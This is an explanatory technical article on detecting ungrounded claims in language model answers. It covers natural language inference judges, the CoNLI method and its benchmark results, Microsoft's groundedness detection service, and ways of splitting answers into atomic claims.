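# Checking language model answers claim by claim with natural language inference

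## Grounded answers and the case for checking them claim by claim

Claim-by-claim checking is a way to find statements in a language model's answer that lack support in the source, the text the answer should be based on. The source may be a document, a transcript, or passages found by a search. A program first splits the answer into short claims. A second model, the judge, then checks whether the source supports each claim. Finally, the program flags the claims that fail, or rewrites the answer to correct or remove them.

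How often models make unsupported claims depends heavily on the setting. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) gave two smaller models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. With no instruction to keep to the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Rates in deployed systems can be far lower. For *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), assessors reviewed 800 conversations from each of two versions of a customer support agent. They found unsupported factual claims in 5.0% of one version's answers and in 0.6% of the other's, whose training penalized such claims. Longer answers are harder to get right. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored long answers to requests about a document, and counted an answer as accurate only if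 it dealt with the request and every claim in it had support. The best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave accurate answers 74.2% of the time.

A small invented example makes the task concrete. The source is a note about a clinic:

> The clinic opened in March 2019 with two doctors. Demand grew in 2021. In 2022 the clinic hired a third doctor and began opening on Saturdays. It stays closed on Sundays.

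A model that has to describe the clinic from this note answers:

> The clinic opened in 2019 with two doctors. It hired a third doctor in 2022 because demand had grown. It now opens all weekend.

Most of this matches the note. The reason for the hire and the Sunday opening do not.

### Grounded is not the same as true

A claim is grounded if the source supports it. The usual test, from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), is whether a generic hearer would affirm the claim with "according to the source" added in front. If a source says only that a clinic opened in 2019, the hearer would affirm "According to the source, the clinic opened in 2019" but not "According to the source, the clinic now opens all weekend."

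The test allows inference. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, the source gives only George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album. The claim that he was 25 when the album came out still counts as grounded, because the subtraction is easy. A claim that is stronger than its source does not count as grounded. Mohammadi accepts a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and rejects one that drops a qualifier, so material about what "most programmes" require does not support an unqualified statement of the required score.

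The generic hearer is an imprecise standard for claims like "the clinic hired a third doctor because demand had grown". Demand grew in 2021 and the clinic hired the doctor in 2022, so many readers will infer that one caused the other. The judge's prompt in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) settles such cases with a rule that a claim is not supported if it adds an unsupported causal detail. Under that rule, "because demand had grown" makes the claim unsupported, however likely it is.

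Being grounded and being true are separate properties, which gives four cases:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "The clinic hired a third doctor in 2022", if the note is right | "The clinic opened in 2019", if the note has the wrong year |
| **Ungrounded** | The name of a real Nobel laureate who does not appear in the source | "The clinic now opens all weekend", if it does in fact close on Sundays |

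*Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces CoNLI, a method that chains inference checks. In the paper's Nobel example, a user asks for some Nobel laureates, and the retrieved text names Anne L'Huillier and Katalin Karikó. The model lists both and adds Annie Ernaux and Carolyn Bertozzi. Both additions are correct, but Lei and colleagues still class them as ungrounded because the retrieved text doesn't name them.

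Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, held that a summary may add background knowledge that isn't in the document if the result is better and factual. This was hard to rely on at the time, since over 90% of what the summarizers in their data added from outside the document was wrong. Newer models can do better. In one experiment by Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, a model with access to tools made 21 claims without the evidence it needed, of which 10 were wrong and 11 were right by accident. The tasks differ too much to read a trend into the two figures, but a claim flagged as unsupported can clearly still be true.

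The better reason to flag true additions, which Mohammadi gives, is that the reader cannot tell which sentence came from the source. Someone asking about visa rules may get the official text in one sentence and the model's possibly outdated memory in the next, with nothing to mark the change. This matters a great deal in admissions advice and probably very little in a list of laureates.

A claim can pass the check even if its source is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality to other measures.

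An answer can also leave out something important, even when its claims are supported. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, tested this on explanations of Formula 1 race strategy, where timing data yields a complete list of the facts that a good explanation should contain. In Portuguese, 89% of Grok 4.3's claims had support, the highest share of any model tested in that language, but they covered only 46% of the relevant facts. When Santillana told five models, in English, to state every supportable fact, average coverage fell from 60% to 47%.

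The check also cannot show whether an answer addresses the question. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". This answer is fully supported but names no specific reasons, so Jacovi and colleagues run a separate check that disqualifies answers of this kind.

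### Natural language inference and its three labels

Natural language inference (NLI) turns the question of support into a choice between three labels. Given two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, the task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built a collection of 570,152 such pairs, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Each person writing for it received the caption of a photo and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", "There are animals outdoors" is entailed, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

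To check an answer, the source takes the place of the premise and each claim takes the place of the hypothesis. The clinic answer contains five claims:

| Claim | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic opened in 2019. | Entailment | Grounded |
| The clinic opened with two doctors. | Entailment | Grounded |
| The clinic hired a third doctor in 2022. | Entailment | Grounded |
| The clinic hired the third doctor because demand had grown. | Neutral | Ungrounded |
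| The clinic now opens all weekend. | Contradiction | Ungrounded |

Lei and colleagues count both "neutral" and "contradiction" as ungrounded. This follows from the test, because nobody would affirm that a claim is true "according to the source" if the source leaves it open. Counting neutral claims as ungrounded also matters a lot in practice. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) sorts the 547 substantive claims that three models made in their reports on one phone's data. The evidence supported 416 and contradicted three. Another 125 had no support, and three were overstated or incomplete. A check for contradictions alone would have missed nearly all the bad claims.

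Merging the neutral and contradiction labels also removes the need to decide whether two sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues discuss one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences are about the same boat and neutral if they are not. In both cases the second claim is ungrounded, because the first sentence does not support it.

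Whether a claim passes still depends on the line between "neutral" and "entailment". People find "neutral" the hardest label to agree on. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, Bowman and colleagues' annotators reached 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. We should therefore expect even a good judge to disagree with a human checker sometimes.

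*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) treats a neutral claim as unsupported rather than contradicted. Keeping these labels separate also helps with correcting claims, because a source usually contains the correction if it contradicts the claim, but not if it doesn't address it.

Some judges are small classifiers trained on NLI data, and others are general language models, often prompted to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict (chain-of-thought prompting). Lei and colleagues use a prompt that instructs the model to repeat the claim, find the related part of the source, reason about the two, and then choose a label.

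### Measuring a judge

Suppose that people have labelled 100 claims by hand and found 20 of them ungrounded. A judge then goes through the same 100, with these invented results:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ungrounded** | 15 | 5 (misses) | 20 |
| **Grounded** | 10 (false alarms) | 70 | 80 |

Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are right, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of ungrounded claims that the judge flags, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.67 here, and it falls sharply if either precision or recall is low.

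These figures treat "ungrounded" as the class to find. Some papers use "grounded" instead, which gives the same judge an F1 of 0.90. Others report macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, which is 0.78 here. Readers need to know which of these a paper reports to interpret its F1 score. Santillana's precision and recall measure the answer instead of the judge. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that have support, and recall is the share of the relevant facts that the answer covers.

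Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of ungrounded claims that the judge flags (15 of 20) and the share of grounded claims that it passes (70 of 80), which comes to 0.81. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 0.85. A judge that passed every claim without reading it would still reach 0.80 on plain accuracy, but only 0.50 on balanced accuracy. GPT-4o did no better with one of the prompts that Jacovi and colleagues tried. It gave the right verdict on 83.7% of responses but passed 98% of the ungrounded ones, and its balanced accuracy works out at 0.50. About 87% of the responses in that test were grounded, so passing everything would have scored slightly higher on plain accuracy.

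Precision also has a weakness, because it depends on how common ungrounded claims are. If only 5 claims in 100 were ungrounded, the judge in the table would keep its recall and balanced accuracy, but its precision would drop from 0.60 to 0.24, so about three flags in four would be false alarms. A judge that does well on a test set with many errors may therefore be tiresome to use on a system that makes few.

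### Seven premises

One reason to split an answer into claims is that an isolated error is easy to miss when the answer is judged as a whole. Oukelmoun and colleagues argue that the correct text around the error hides it. Three of the clinic answer's five claims are fine, so someone judging the whole answer could easily call it well supported. Checking each claim separately also shows where the errors are, which a single score for the answer cannot do.

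That makes the procedure plausible, but a good deal more has to hold before it is worth running. As an argument, it rests on seven premises:

1. Claims preserve what the answer says. Splitting can break this. Cut the clinic answer's second sentence into "the clinic hired a third doctor in 2022" and "demand had grown", and both claims pass, because the error lay in the word "because".

2. A judge can decide single claims. It has to register that a weekend includes Sunday, and that a hire which follows a rise in demand need not result from it.

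3. The verdicts add up to a reliable verdict on the answer. If one ungrounded claim is enough to fail an answer, then one false alarm is enough to fail a sound one, and long answers offer many chances for it.

4. Splitting beats judging larger units. The same judge could give one verdict per sentence, or one for the whole answer, and the argument that errors hide in correct text is only a reason to expect that it would do worse.

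5. The gain is worth the cost. The clinic answer takes five verdicts instead of one, plus the work of splitting it.

6. A program can repair flagged claims without much loss. "Opens all weekend" could become "opens on Saturdays", while the reason for the hire would have to go. Anyone who wants only warnings can do without this premise.

7. A caution instruction, meaning a line in the prompt that tells the model to keep to the source or to decline, would not do as well. There is already some evidence against this one: in Mohammadi's small test, a single added instruction stopped nearly all of the gap-filling.

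## CoNLI, a method that chains inference checks

CoNLI (Chain of Natural Language Inference) is an early attempt at the whole procedure, from splitting an answer to repairing it. Lei and colleagues at Microsoft Responsible AI released it in October 2023 and presented it at a workshop at the NeurIPS machine learning conference that year, as *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Hallucinations*. They built it for developers who can call a language model but cannot retrain it or change how it generates text. It needs a source, a finished answer, an off-the-shelf tool for finding names and numbers, and a model that follows prompts.

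The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would score. The paper is still useful because it includes the full prompts and tests detection and rewriting separately, so readers can see where the gains came from.

### The algorithm

CoNLI handles an answer in five steps:

1. A standard sentence splitter cuts the answer into sentences. CoNLI drops any that contain nothing factual to judge, though the experiments skipped this filter for short answers.
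2. The judge compares each sentence with the whole source, writes out its reasoning, and settles on entailment, contradiction or neutral. Only entailment passes.
3. For each sentence that passes, an entity recognizer (a program that finds names, numbers and similar items) picks out the entities. The judge then sees the same sentence once per entity, with that entity tagged, and decides only whether the source supports the tagged part.
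4. CoNLI flags the sentence if the sentence check or any of the entity checks fails.
5. A second prompt supplies the source, the answer and the reason for each flag, and the model rewrites the flagged sentences.

Lei and colleagues added the third step because they found that a model judging a whole sentence can overlook details and respond to its general sense. They used a Microsoft recognizer that distinguishes 37 types of entity and kept nine: people, job types, locations, events, skills, date ranges, durations, numbers and currencies. This set did best on average on their validation data, although the best set differed for each dataset. Organizations are not among the nine, so company names don't get a second check.

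CoNLI checks whole sentences rather than atomic claims, then checks the same sentences again with one entity tagged at a time. It does not split a sentence that states both a fact and a reason for it. It also leaves pronouns as they are, so the judge has to infer from the source what "it" refers to.

The clinic answer has three sentences, and CoNLI would handle them roughly like this:

| Sentence | Sentence check | Entity checks |
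|---|---|---|
| The clinic opened in 2019 with two doctors. | Passes | "2019", "two" and "doctors" all pass |
| It hired a third doctor in 2022 because demand had grown. | Should fail, but could pass | If it passes, "doctor" and "2022" pass too |
| It now opens all weekend. | Fails | Not needed |

Entity checks help with errors like a wrong year or number of doctors, but they cannot catch the unsupported reason in the second sentence, since "because" is not an entity. If the sentence check misses a wrong cause, a wrong comparison or a dropped "not", the later checks are unlikely to find it.

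The rewriting step should change the third sentence to "It now opens on Saturdays." If the judge flags the second sentence, the best repair is to cut the reason and keep the statement about the hire. However, the rewriting prompt instructs the model to remove sentences that are hard to correct because the source has too little information, so the model could delete the whole sentence, including the supported fact.

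### The judge's prompt

The prompt gives the judge two worked examples. In the first, the premise describes the Academy Awards, and one hypothesis is that Will Smith won an Oscar in 2022. This is true, but the sample answer rejects it because the premise doesn't mention him. The second example shows how to judge a tagged word, using a definition of "allophone", a Quebec term for a resident whose first language is neither French nor English.

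The most important rule in the prompt is that the judge should be conservative and mark a failure only when "very confident". This can conflict with the instruction to fail any claim that has no related passage in the source. A model that tries to follow both will probably flag clear fabrications and pass doubtful claims, such as the reason for the clinic's hire.

Some other rules look like leftovers from a particular product. The judge has to assume that today is March 24, 2023. It has to pass a claim if the only error is someone's age, so a claim that George Harrison was 35 when his first solo album came out would pass. A hypothesis of fewer than three words passes if those words occur in the source, whatever the context. Lei and colleagues describe CoNLI as free of domain-specific prompt engineering, which is hard to reconcile with these rules. Anyone reusing the prompt should probably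 delete the rule about ages first.

### How well it detects ungrounded text

Lei and colleagues tested the judge on six sets of labelled examples. Two come from HaluEval, a benchmark that gives each source one sound answer and one deliberately falsified answer. The other four contain summaries that summarization models wrote and people checked. Where the checkers gave a score instead of a yes or no, Lei and colleagues counted any summary below the top score as ungrounded.

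Lei and colleagues mainly compared CoNLI with AlignScore, a much smaller trained model that scores how well a source supports a text from 0 to 1. The user must choose the score at which a text passes. Lei and colleagues tried the default of 0.5 and a tuned value of 0.74, which gave AlignScore its best average over the same six sets. Tuning on the test data favors AlignScore, because a developer with a new kind of document would not know the best value, which ranged from 0.14 on one set to 0.94 on another.

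The scores below are macro-F1. Those in the last two columns are approximate, calculated from the paper's separate F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded items.

| Set | Ungrounded items | AlignScore, default | AlignScore, tuned | CoNLI with GPT-4 | Ungrounded items CoNLI flags | Grounded items CoNLI flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluSum2130 | 1,065 of 2,130 | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.677 | 53% | 17% |
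| HaluQA4170 | 2,085 of 4,170 | 0.783 | 0.750 | 0.849 | 76% | 6% |
| **Synthetic average** | | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.763 | | |
| FactCC503 | 62 of 503 | 0.820 | 0.765 | 0.876 | 74% | 2% |
| SummEval | 294 of 1,600 | 0.656 | 0.753 | 0.784 | 52% | 3% |
| QAGS-CNNDM | 122 of 235 | 0.549 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 70% | 9% |
| QAGS-XSUM | 123 of 239 | 0.723 | 0.745 | 0.812 | 75% | 12% |
| **Human-annotated average** | | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.818 | | |

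(AlignScore's four default scores on the annotated sets actually average 0.687. The paper gives 0.695.)

CoNLI has the best average on both kinds of data and the best score on every set except QAGS-CNNDM, where the tuned AlignScore does better. Its lead on HaluSum2130 is very small. GPT-3.5 did nearly as well as GPT-4 on the synthetic data, with an average of 0.741.

CoNLI does less well in the last two columns. It missed between a quarter and a half of the ungrounded items, and on every set that share was larger than the share of grounded items it wrongly flagged. The instruction to fail a claim only when very confident could explain this pattern, but the paper reports no run without that instruction to confirm it.

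These results are also hard to apply to a real system, because half of the synthetic items were false by design. If only one summary in 20 were ungrounded, about one flag in seven would be correct at the HaluSum2130 rates, and a little under two in three at the FactCC503 rates. However, the FactCC503 rates are based on only 62 ungrounded sentences.

Lei and colleagues also ran HaluEval's own detection prompt on the two synthetic sets, where it averaged 0.606 with GPT-4. CoNLI's sentence check alone averaged 0.749 with the same model, so most of CoNLI's lead over this baseline came from a better first prompt and very little from the chain. Part of the lead may also come from GPT-4's trouble following the labels in the HaluEval prompt's examples. Lei and colleagues had to add a sentence explaining those labels.

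### What the entity checks add

Lei and colleagues ran the sentence checks and entity checks separately and together on three of the sets to find out what each stage contributes. With GPT-4, adding entity checks to sentence checks raised macro-F1 from 0.666 to 0.677 on HaluSum2130, from 0.832 to 0.844 on HaluQA4170 and from 0.858 to 0.876 on FactCC503. The last gain amounts to detecting three or four more of the 62 ungrounded sentences. GPT-3.5 gained more, between 0.026 and 0.036, as one would expect if weaker models overlook more details.

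These gains are small compared with the differences between the paper's own scores for the same system, so gains of about 0.01 are hard to trust. The full system with GPT-3.5 scores 0.664 on HaluSum2130 in this comparison but 0.633 in the main results. With the lower score, the entity checks would have added only 0.005. The system's two scores on HaluQA4170 also differ, by 0.008 with GPT-3.5 and by 0.005 with GPT-4.

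On HaluSum2130, the entity checks may not have helped. The F1 scores for the two classes imply that with GPT-4, the checks raised the share of falsified summaries caught from about 43% to 53%, but also raised the share of sound summaries wrongly flagged from about 5% to 17%. Balanced accuracy stayed at about 0.69 or fell slightly. More false alarms are a risk of flagging a sentence when any one check fails. On HaluQA4170, which has shorter answers, the extra checks caught a few more errors with almost no increase in false alarms.

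Another Microsoft team found a reason to doubt that entities are the main problem. In *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found errors in 34 of 500 model outputs. Of the errors that could be checked against the source, only 5% came from an entity that wasn't in the source. That is at most one or two cases, and CoNLI's entity check is broader, because it can also catch an entity that is in the source but has the wrong role in the output. On a larger benchmark of 1,400 summaries, however, a check that looked only for unsupported entities reached an F1 of 44, compared with 56 for a small NLI model and 63 for GPT-4.

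### What the rewriting achieves

The rewriting prompt tells the model to act as a proofreader and leave every unflagged sentence unchanged. The model has to follow the judge's reasons without reconsidering them, so that it can focus on producing fluent text. As a result, it also makes unnecessary edits to sentences that were flagged by mistake.

Lei and colleagues compared answers from three of the sets before and after rewriting. They used AlignScore to measure support on a scale of 0 to 100. The figures for CoNLI's own judge are the percentage of answers in which it detects nothing ungrounded. ROUGE-L measures how much of the wording overlaps with a reference answer.

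| Set | AlignScore | CoNLI's own judge | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluSum2130 | 57.5 → 76.1 | 49.5 → 66.0 | 34.4 → 35.5 |
| HaluQA4170 | 28.4 → 76.2 | 24.1 → 80.2 | 9.0 → 25.4 |
| FactCC503 | 82.0 → 90.8 | 88.3 → 96.2 | 28.8 → 28.4 |

The rise on HaluQA4170 is large, but the starting answers on the two synthetic sets seem to be only the falsified ones. CoNLI's judge passed 24% of the HaluQA4170 answers before rewriting, which matches the share of falsified answers it missed in the detection test. If they are all falsified, these two sets show how well the rewriter repairs bad answers, but not how often it damages good ones. FactCC503 is more like ordinary use, since most of its sentences were already grounded. Support still rose there, while overlap with the reference fell slightly.

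Results from CoNLI's own judge are weak evidence that the rewriting works, because the rewriter is given the problems that judge flags, and a rewrite that addresses them should do well when the same judge checks it again. Even so, a third of the rewritten HaluSum2130 summaries still failed. If the rewriter left passing answers unchanged, only about a third of the flagged summaries passed after rewriting, compared with about three quarters of the flagged HaluQA4170 answers.

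AlignScore is better evidence because the rewriting didn't use it, although deleting a sentence can raise its score as easily as correcting one. Scores from FactCC, an older trained classifier, rose by only three to four points on each set. FactCC had been poor at detecting errors in the synthetic data, so this small rise is weak evidence either way.

All of these measures are automatic, and none shows whether a reader would prefer the new answer. The experiments compare the new answer only with the raw one. They do not test whether adding an instruction to keep to the source to the original prompt could have prevented some of the same errors without any checking.

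### Later work and Microsoft's service

Lei and Li, who led the work on CoNLI, later moved away from chained prompts. *FactCG*, their 2025 paper with colleagues, describes such methods as too costly for real applications, citing CoNLI as one example because it sends each entity to the model in turn. The paper proposes a small model trained as a judge instead.

To train FactCG, Lei and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the relations between entities in a document and write claims that connect several of these relations. Removing one of the relations from the document makes the claim ungrounded, so the labels come from how the examples were made and not from a model's judgment. On 11 datasets, the best version of FactCG averaged 77.2% balanced accuracy, against 75.9% for GPT-4o. FactCG had some advantage because Lei and colleagues tuned its pass mark separately for each dataset on held-out validation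 examples. The comparison did not include CoNLI, so it is unknown how CoNLI would do against its successor.

Wang and colleagues also kept large language models out of the detection step of their production service, mainly because of cost. They combined an entity check, a small NLI model and a model that marks unsupported words to detect errors, and used GPT-4 only to rewrite the flagged text. In a test on 630 summary points, the service flagged 25. A human checker agreed with 15 of the flags and found that GPT-4 had fixed 10 of those. The checker looked only at flagged points, so the test doesn't measure how many errors the service missed.

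In March 2024, Microsoft launched groundedness detection, a related check that it sells to outside developers. According to the launch post (kenarcher, 2024), asking a language model in a follow-up request whether an answer is grounded missed too many ungrounded claims, so Microsoft trained a custom model for NLI instead. The service has the same aim as CoNLI and uses the same three labels, but it is not a product version of CoNLI.

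The correction feature, which Microsoft announced that September, is closer to CoNLI's last step. As katelynrothney (2024) explains in *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*, before the user sees the answer, a flagged sentence triggers a new request to the language model, which rewrites the sentence if the source has related content and may drop it if not.

In 2026 the service is still a preview. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* page describes a fast mode, which only reports whether text is grounded, and a slower mode, which also explains each flag. Developers can specify whether the text is medical or general, and whether it is a summary or an answer to a question. The page gives no accuracy figures, so buyers have to measure accuracy themselves.

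Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a limit of 55,000 characters of source and 7,500 characters of text per request, with English as the only supported language. According to Microsoft's guardrail documentation, the check works on models but not yet on agents. Developers can add it to an agent's guardrail, but it will have no effect.

The worked examples on the *Groundedness detection* page are all easy ones, in which the answer has a wrong name, number, date or version and the source contains the right one. None has an invented reason or a claim that the source doesn't address. Even so, one correction is questionable. A user asks for the current interest rate, and the answer gives 5%, but the source puts the rate at 4.5% "as of July 2024". The corrected answer, "The interest rate is 4.5%", is itself ungrounded on a strict reading, because it drops the date and presents an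 old figure as the current one.

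## Splitting an answer into claims

CoNLI avoids most of the risks of splitting because its judge checks whole sentences. Many other methods split each sentence into smaller claims and give the judge only those claims. This makes an error easier to locate, but the judge cannot detect an error that was lost when the sentence was split. The procedure therefore depends on the first premise, that the claims together have the same meaning as the answer.

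### Atomic claims

An atomic claim is a short statement that asserts one fact and makes sense by itself. A sentence can contain several. The second sentence of the clinic answer contains two, that the clinic hired a third doctor in 2022 and that it did so because demand had grown. An entity such as "2022" is not a claim, because it can't be true or false by itself. A question such as "When did the clinic hire a third doctor?" isn't a claim either, because it doesn't assert anything. Some fact-checking systems turn text into questions, but they then have to find the answers before reaching a verdict.

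A single fact is hard to define. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York can be split into one claim per state, but those claims can be split again, eventually down to "California exists". They see no clear place to stop, so they leave atomicity out of their criteria for a good split.

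A workable rule is to split a claim only if a source could support one part and not the other. If an answer says that a clinic hired someone in a certain year, the year may need its own claim, because a source could confirm the hire but give a different year. "The clinic exists" doesn't need to be a separate claim, because any source that supports the hire also supports that.

Some statements shouldn't be split at all, because any smaller piece would lose the point. An example in *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) is a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct.

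### What a good split must achieve

We can state the two most important requirements in terms of entailment. Let S be a sentence in the answer and c₁, …, cₙ the claims that a splitter makes from it.

- The split is faithful if S entails every claim cᵢ.
- The split is complete if c₁, …, cₙ together entail S.

A split that fails the first test tends to cause false alarms, because the judge rejects something the answer never said. A split that fails the second causes misses, because the source can support every claim without supporting S. Misses are more serious because a reader can check a false alarm and dismiss it, but nothing alerts them to a miss.

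Each claim should also make sense on its own, since the judge usually sees it without the rest of the answer. Claims should be checkable, which rules out greetings and advice, and they should not repeat each other. Song and colleagues found that one splitter turned a single remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best, and one of the best in the world. If the house is not a museum, one mistake produces three unsupported claims.

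### How the main methods split

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to check biographies written by language models, splits the entire text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. It does not replace pronouns, so a claim may begin with "His notable film credits" and never name the actor.

VeriScore, the method of Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim describes a single event or state, with any details of time and place needed to identify it, so "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" stays in one piece. If the year is wrong, the whole claim fails, and the result doesn't show which part was wrong. The splitter receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace pronouns while extracting claims.

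Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, show what both methods did with one sentence from a biography of Harrison Ford. The sentence gives his date of birth, his birthplace, and his parents: Dorothy, a former radio actress, and John William "Christopher" Ford, an advertising executive. These are some of the claims:

| FActScore | VeriScore |
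|---|---|
| He was born on July 13, 1942. | Harrison Ford was born on July 13, 1942. |
| He was born in 1942. | Harrison Ford was born in Chicago, Illinois. |
| 1942 is a year. | Harrison Ford's father was a former radio actress named Dorothy. |
| July is a month. | Harrison Ford's father was an advertising executive named John William "Christopher" Ford. |

The FActScore split keeps repeating the birth date and never mentions Chicago or the parents. The VeriScore split is much better, but it lists Ford's mother as a second father. The judge rejected the original sentence after either split, even though it was correct. Small models produced these splits, so the mistake about the parents probably comes from the model rather than VeriScore's instructions.

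Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft, divides the work into three steps, each with its own prompt:

1. Selection. The model decides whether a sentence contains anything checkable and removes the rest. From a sentence about an explosion that spins a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it keeps the number and drops the adjective.
2. Clarification. The model looks for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning. If a sentence credits AI with advances in energy and farming at two companies, each company may have made both advances or only one. The model settles on a reading only if the context would lead most readers to agree on it. Otherwise Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.
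3. Splitting. The model writes the claims and puts words that it inferred from the context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]."

The brackets are useful because they show a person reviewing a flag which words were inferred, and inferred words are less reliable than words from the answer.

VeriScore and Claimify were designed for checking text against the web, and their definitions of "checkable" are too narrow for checking an answer against a given source. Claimify's selection step removed a warning that some organisms may not survive without conservation efforts, because speculation can't be verified, but it is possible to verify whether a source contains that warning. Opinions can be checked the same way, for example by looking at whether a hotel review calls the rooms noisy. A grounding check should keep predictions and opinions that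 the answer presents as coming from the source. It should also mark dropped sentences as unchecked, since users could easily assume that a sentence without a flag has passed.

### How much context a claim needs

Standalone rewriting means replacing pronouns and vague references so that a claim makes sense without the rest of the answer. Replacing "she" with a name is often enough, but not always. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. If a search returns pages about more than one Ann Jansson, the judge may accept evidence about the wrong one. Writing "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" prevents this. Adding her date of birth and her club would go too far, because the judge would then need evidence for those details, and many documents about her won't have it.

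Gunjal and Durrett call a claim with just enough context a molecular fact. Among the wordings that uniquely identify the people and events in the claim, it should be the one that the most documents would support. In their method, a model first checks whether the claim's main subject could be confused with another and identifies what kind of detail, such as a profession, would tell them apart. The model then adds that detail from the answer.

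Adding too much context to a claim causes false alarms. In one of Gunjal and Durrett's examples, "The album was released in 2018" is rewritten as a claim about a compilation album. The new claim fails if the source gives the year but doesn't mention that the album is a compilation. They tested for this problem on a dataset of 812 claims, using evidence written to support the original claim but not the added detail. A simple rewriting prompt added needless, risky detail to 9.6% of the claims. The more restrained prompt from SAFE, a 2024 method that builds on FActScore, did so for 1.7%.

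Too little context also causes errors. On 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, the judge reached the right verdict, using evidence about the right person, for 68.7% of bare claims and 74.7% of molecular facts. Claims from the simple prompt did slightly better, at 76.2%, but were often overloaded. Molecular facts did best on unsupported claims, but only raised accuracy from 22.4% to 38.8%, so naming the right person solves only part of the problem.

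Metropolitansky and Larson object that the method relies on the model's memory to spot ambiguous names and forces the model to choose a reading, which can introduce new errors. They also argue that people are poor judges of whether a claim has enough context. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if he was talking only about electric vehicles, his views on healthcare could make the claim appear false. People may also think a claim about "the court" that halted the Florida recount needs more context, even though only one court fits that description.

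The Claimify paper proposes testing whether missing context changes a claim's verdict. The test adds as much context as possible to a second version of each claim, checks both versions, and compares the verdicts. With Google as the source of evidence, the verdict changed for about 12% of Claimify's claims and 12% to 13% of the claims from three other methods. Some of these changes must come from the search, since the two versions retrieve different pages. A system that checks every claim against the same document would avoid those changes and would rarely confuse two people with the same name. It would still need to replace pronouns, especially when the source has many speakers, as in a meeting transcript.

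### Four kinds of splitting error

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, looked at cases where a judge was right about a whole text but wrong after a model had split it. They sorted the splitting errors into four kinds:

| Error | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | The text says that France cancelled visas and deported people because of a politician's criticism. The claims mention only the cancellations and deportations. | Misses |
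| Ambiguity | "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", without naming the bacterium | Misses or false alarms |
| Too many fragments | "I am an AI language model", from an answer about a fighter jet | Wasted checks and distorted scores |
| Changed meaning | The text says that two Filipino national figures founded the World Bank. The claims say that they did not. | Misses or false alarms |

In the World Bank example, the model seems to have corrected the text while splitting it. The judge then checks the corrected claim, and the original falsehood can go undetected. A splitter therefore has to copy mistakes as faithfully as facts, which goes against what language models usually learn to do.

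The categories can overlap. If a text says that North America, Europe and Asia surround the Arctic Ocean, a separate claim for each continent is both too fragmented and wrong, since no single continent surrounds it.

Hu and colleagues found that FActScore tends to produce too many fragments, while VeriScore tends to lose context. Both problems appear in their example of an answer about the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter. FActScore made eight claims, including "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which omits what it is a factor in. VeriScore made five clear claims but left out the answer's final sentence, about what the aircraft's success would depend on. The general finding is based on GPT-4o's labels. People agreed with these on 83% of a sample of 100 splits, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any individual label.

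### The missing "because"

The hardest case is a sentence whose only error is in the link between two facts, like the clinic answer's sentence about the third doctor. If the splitter produces only one claim about the hire and another about the growth in demand, both claims are faithful, clear, checkable and distinct, and both pass. A better judge would not help, because neither claim contains the error.

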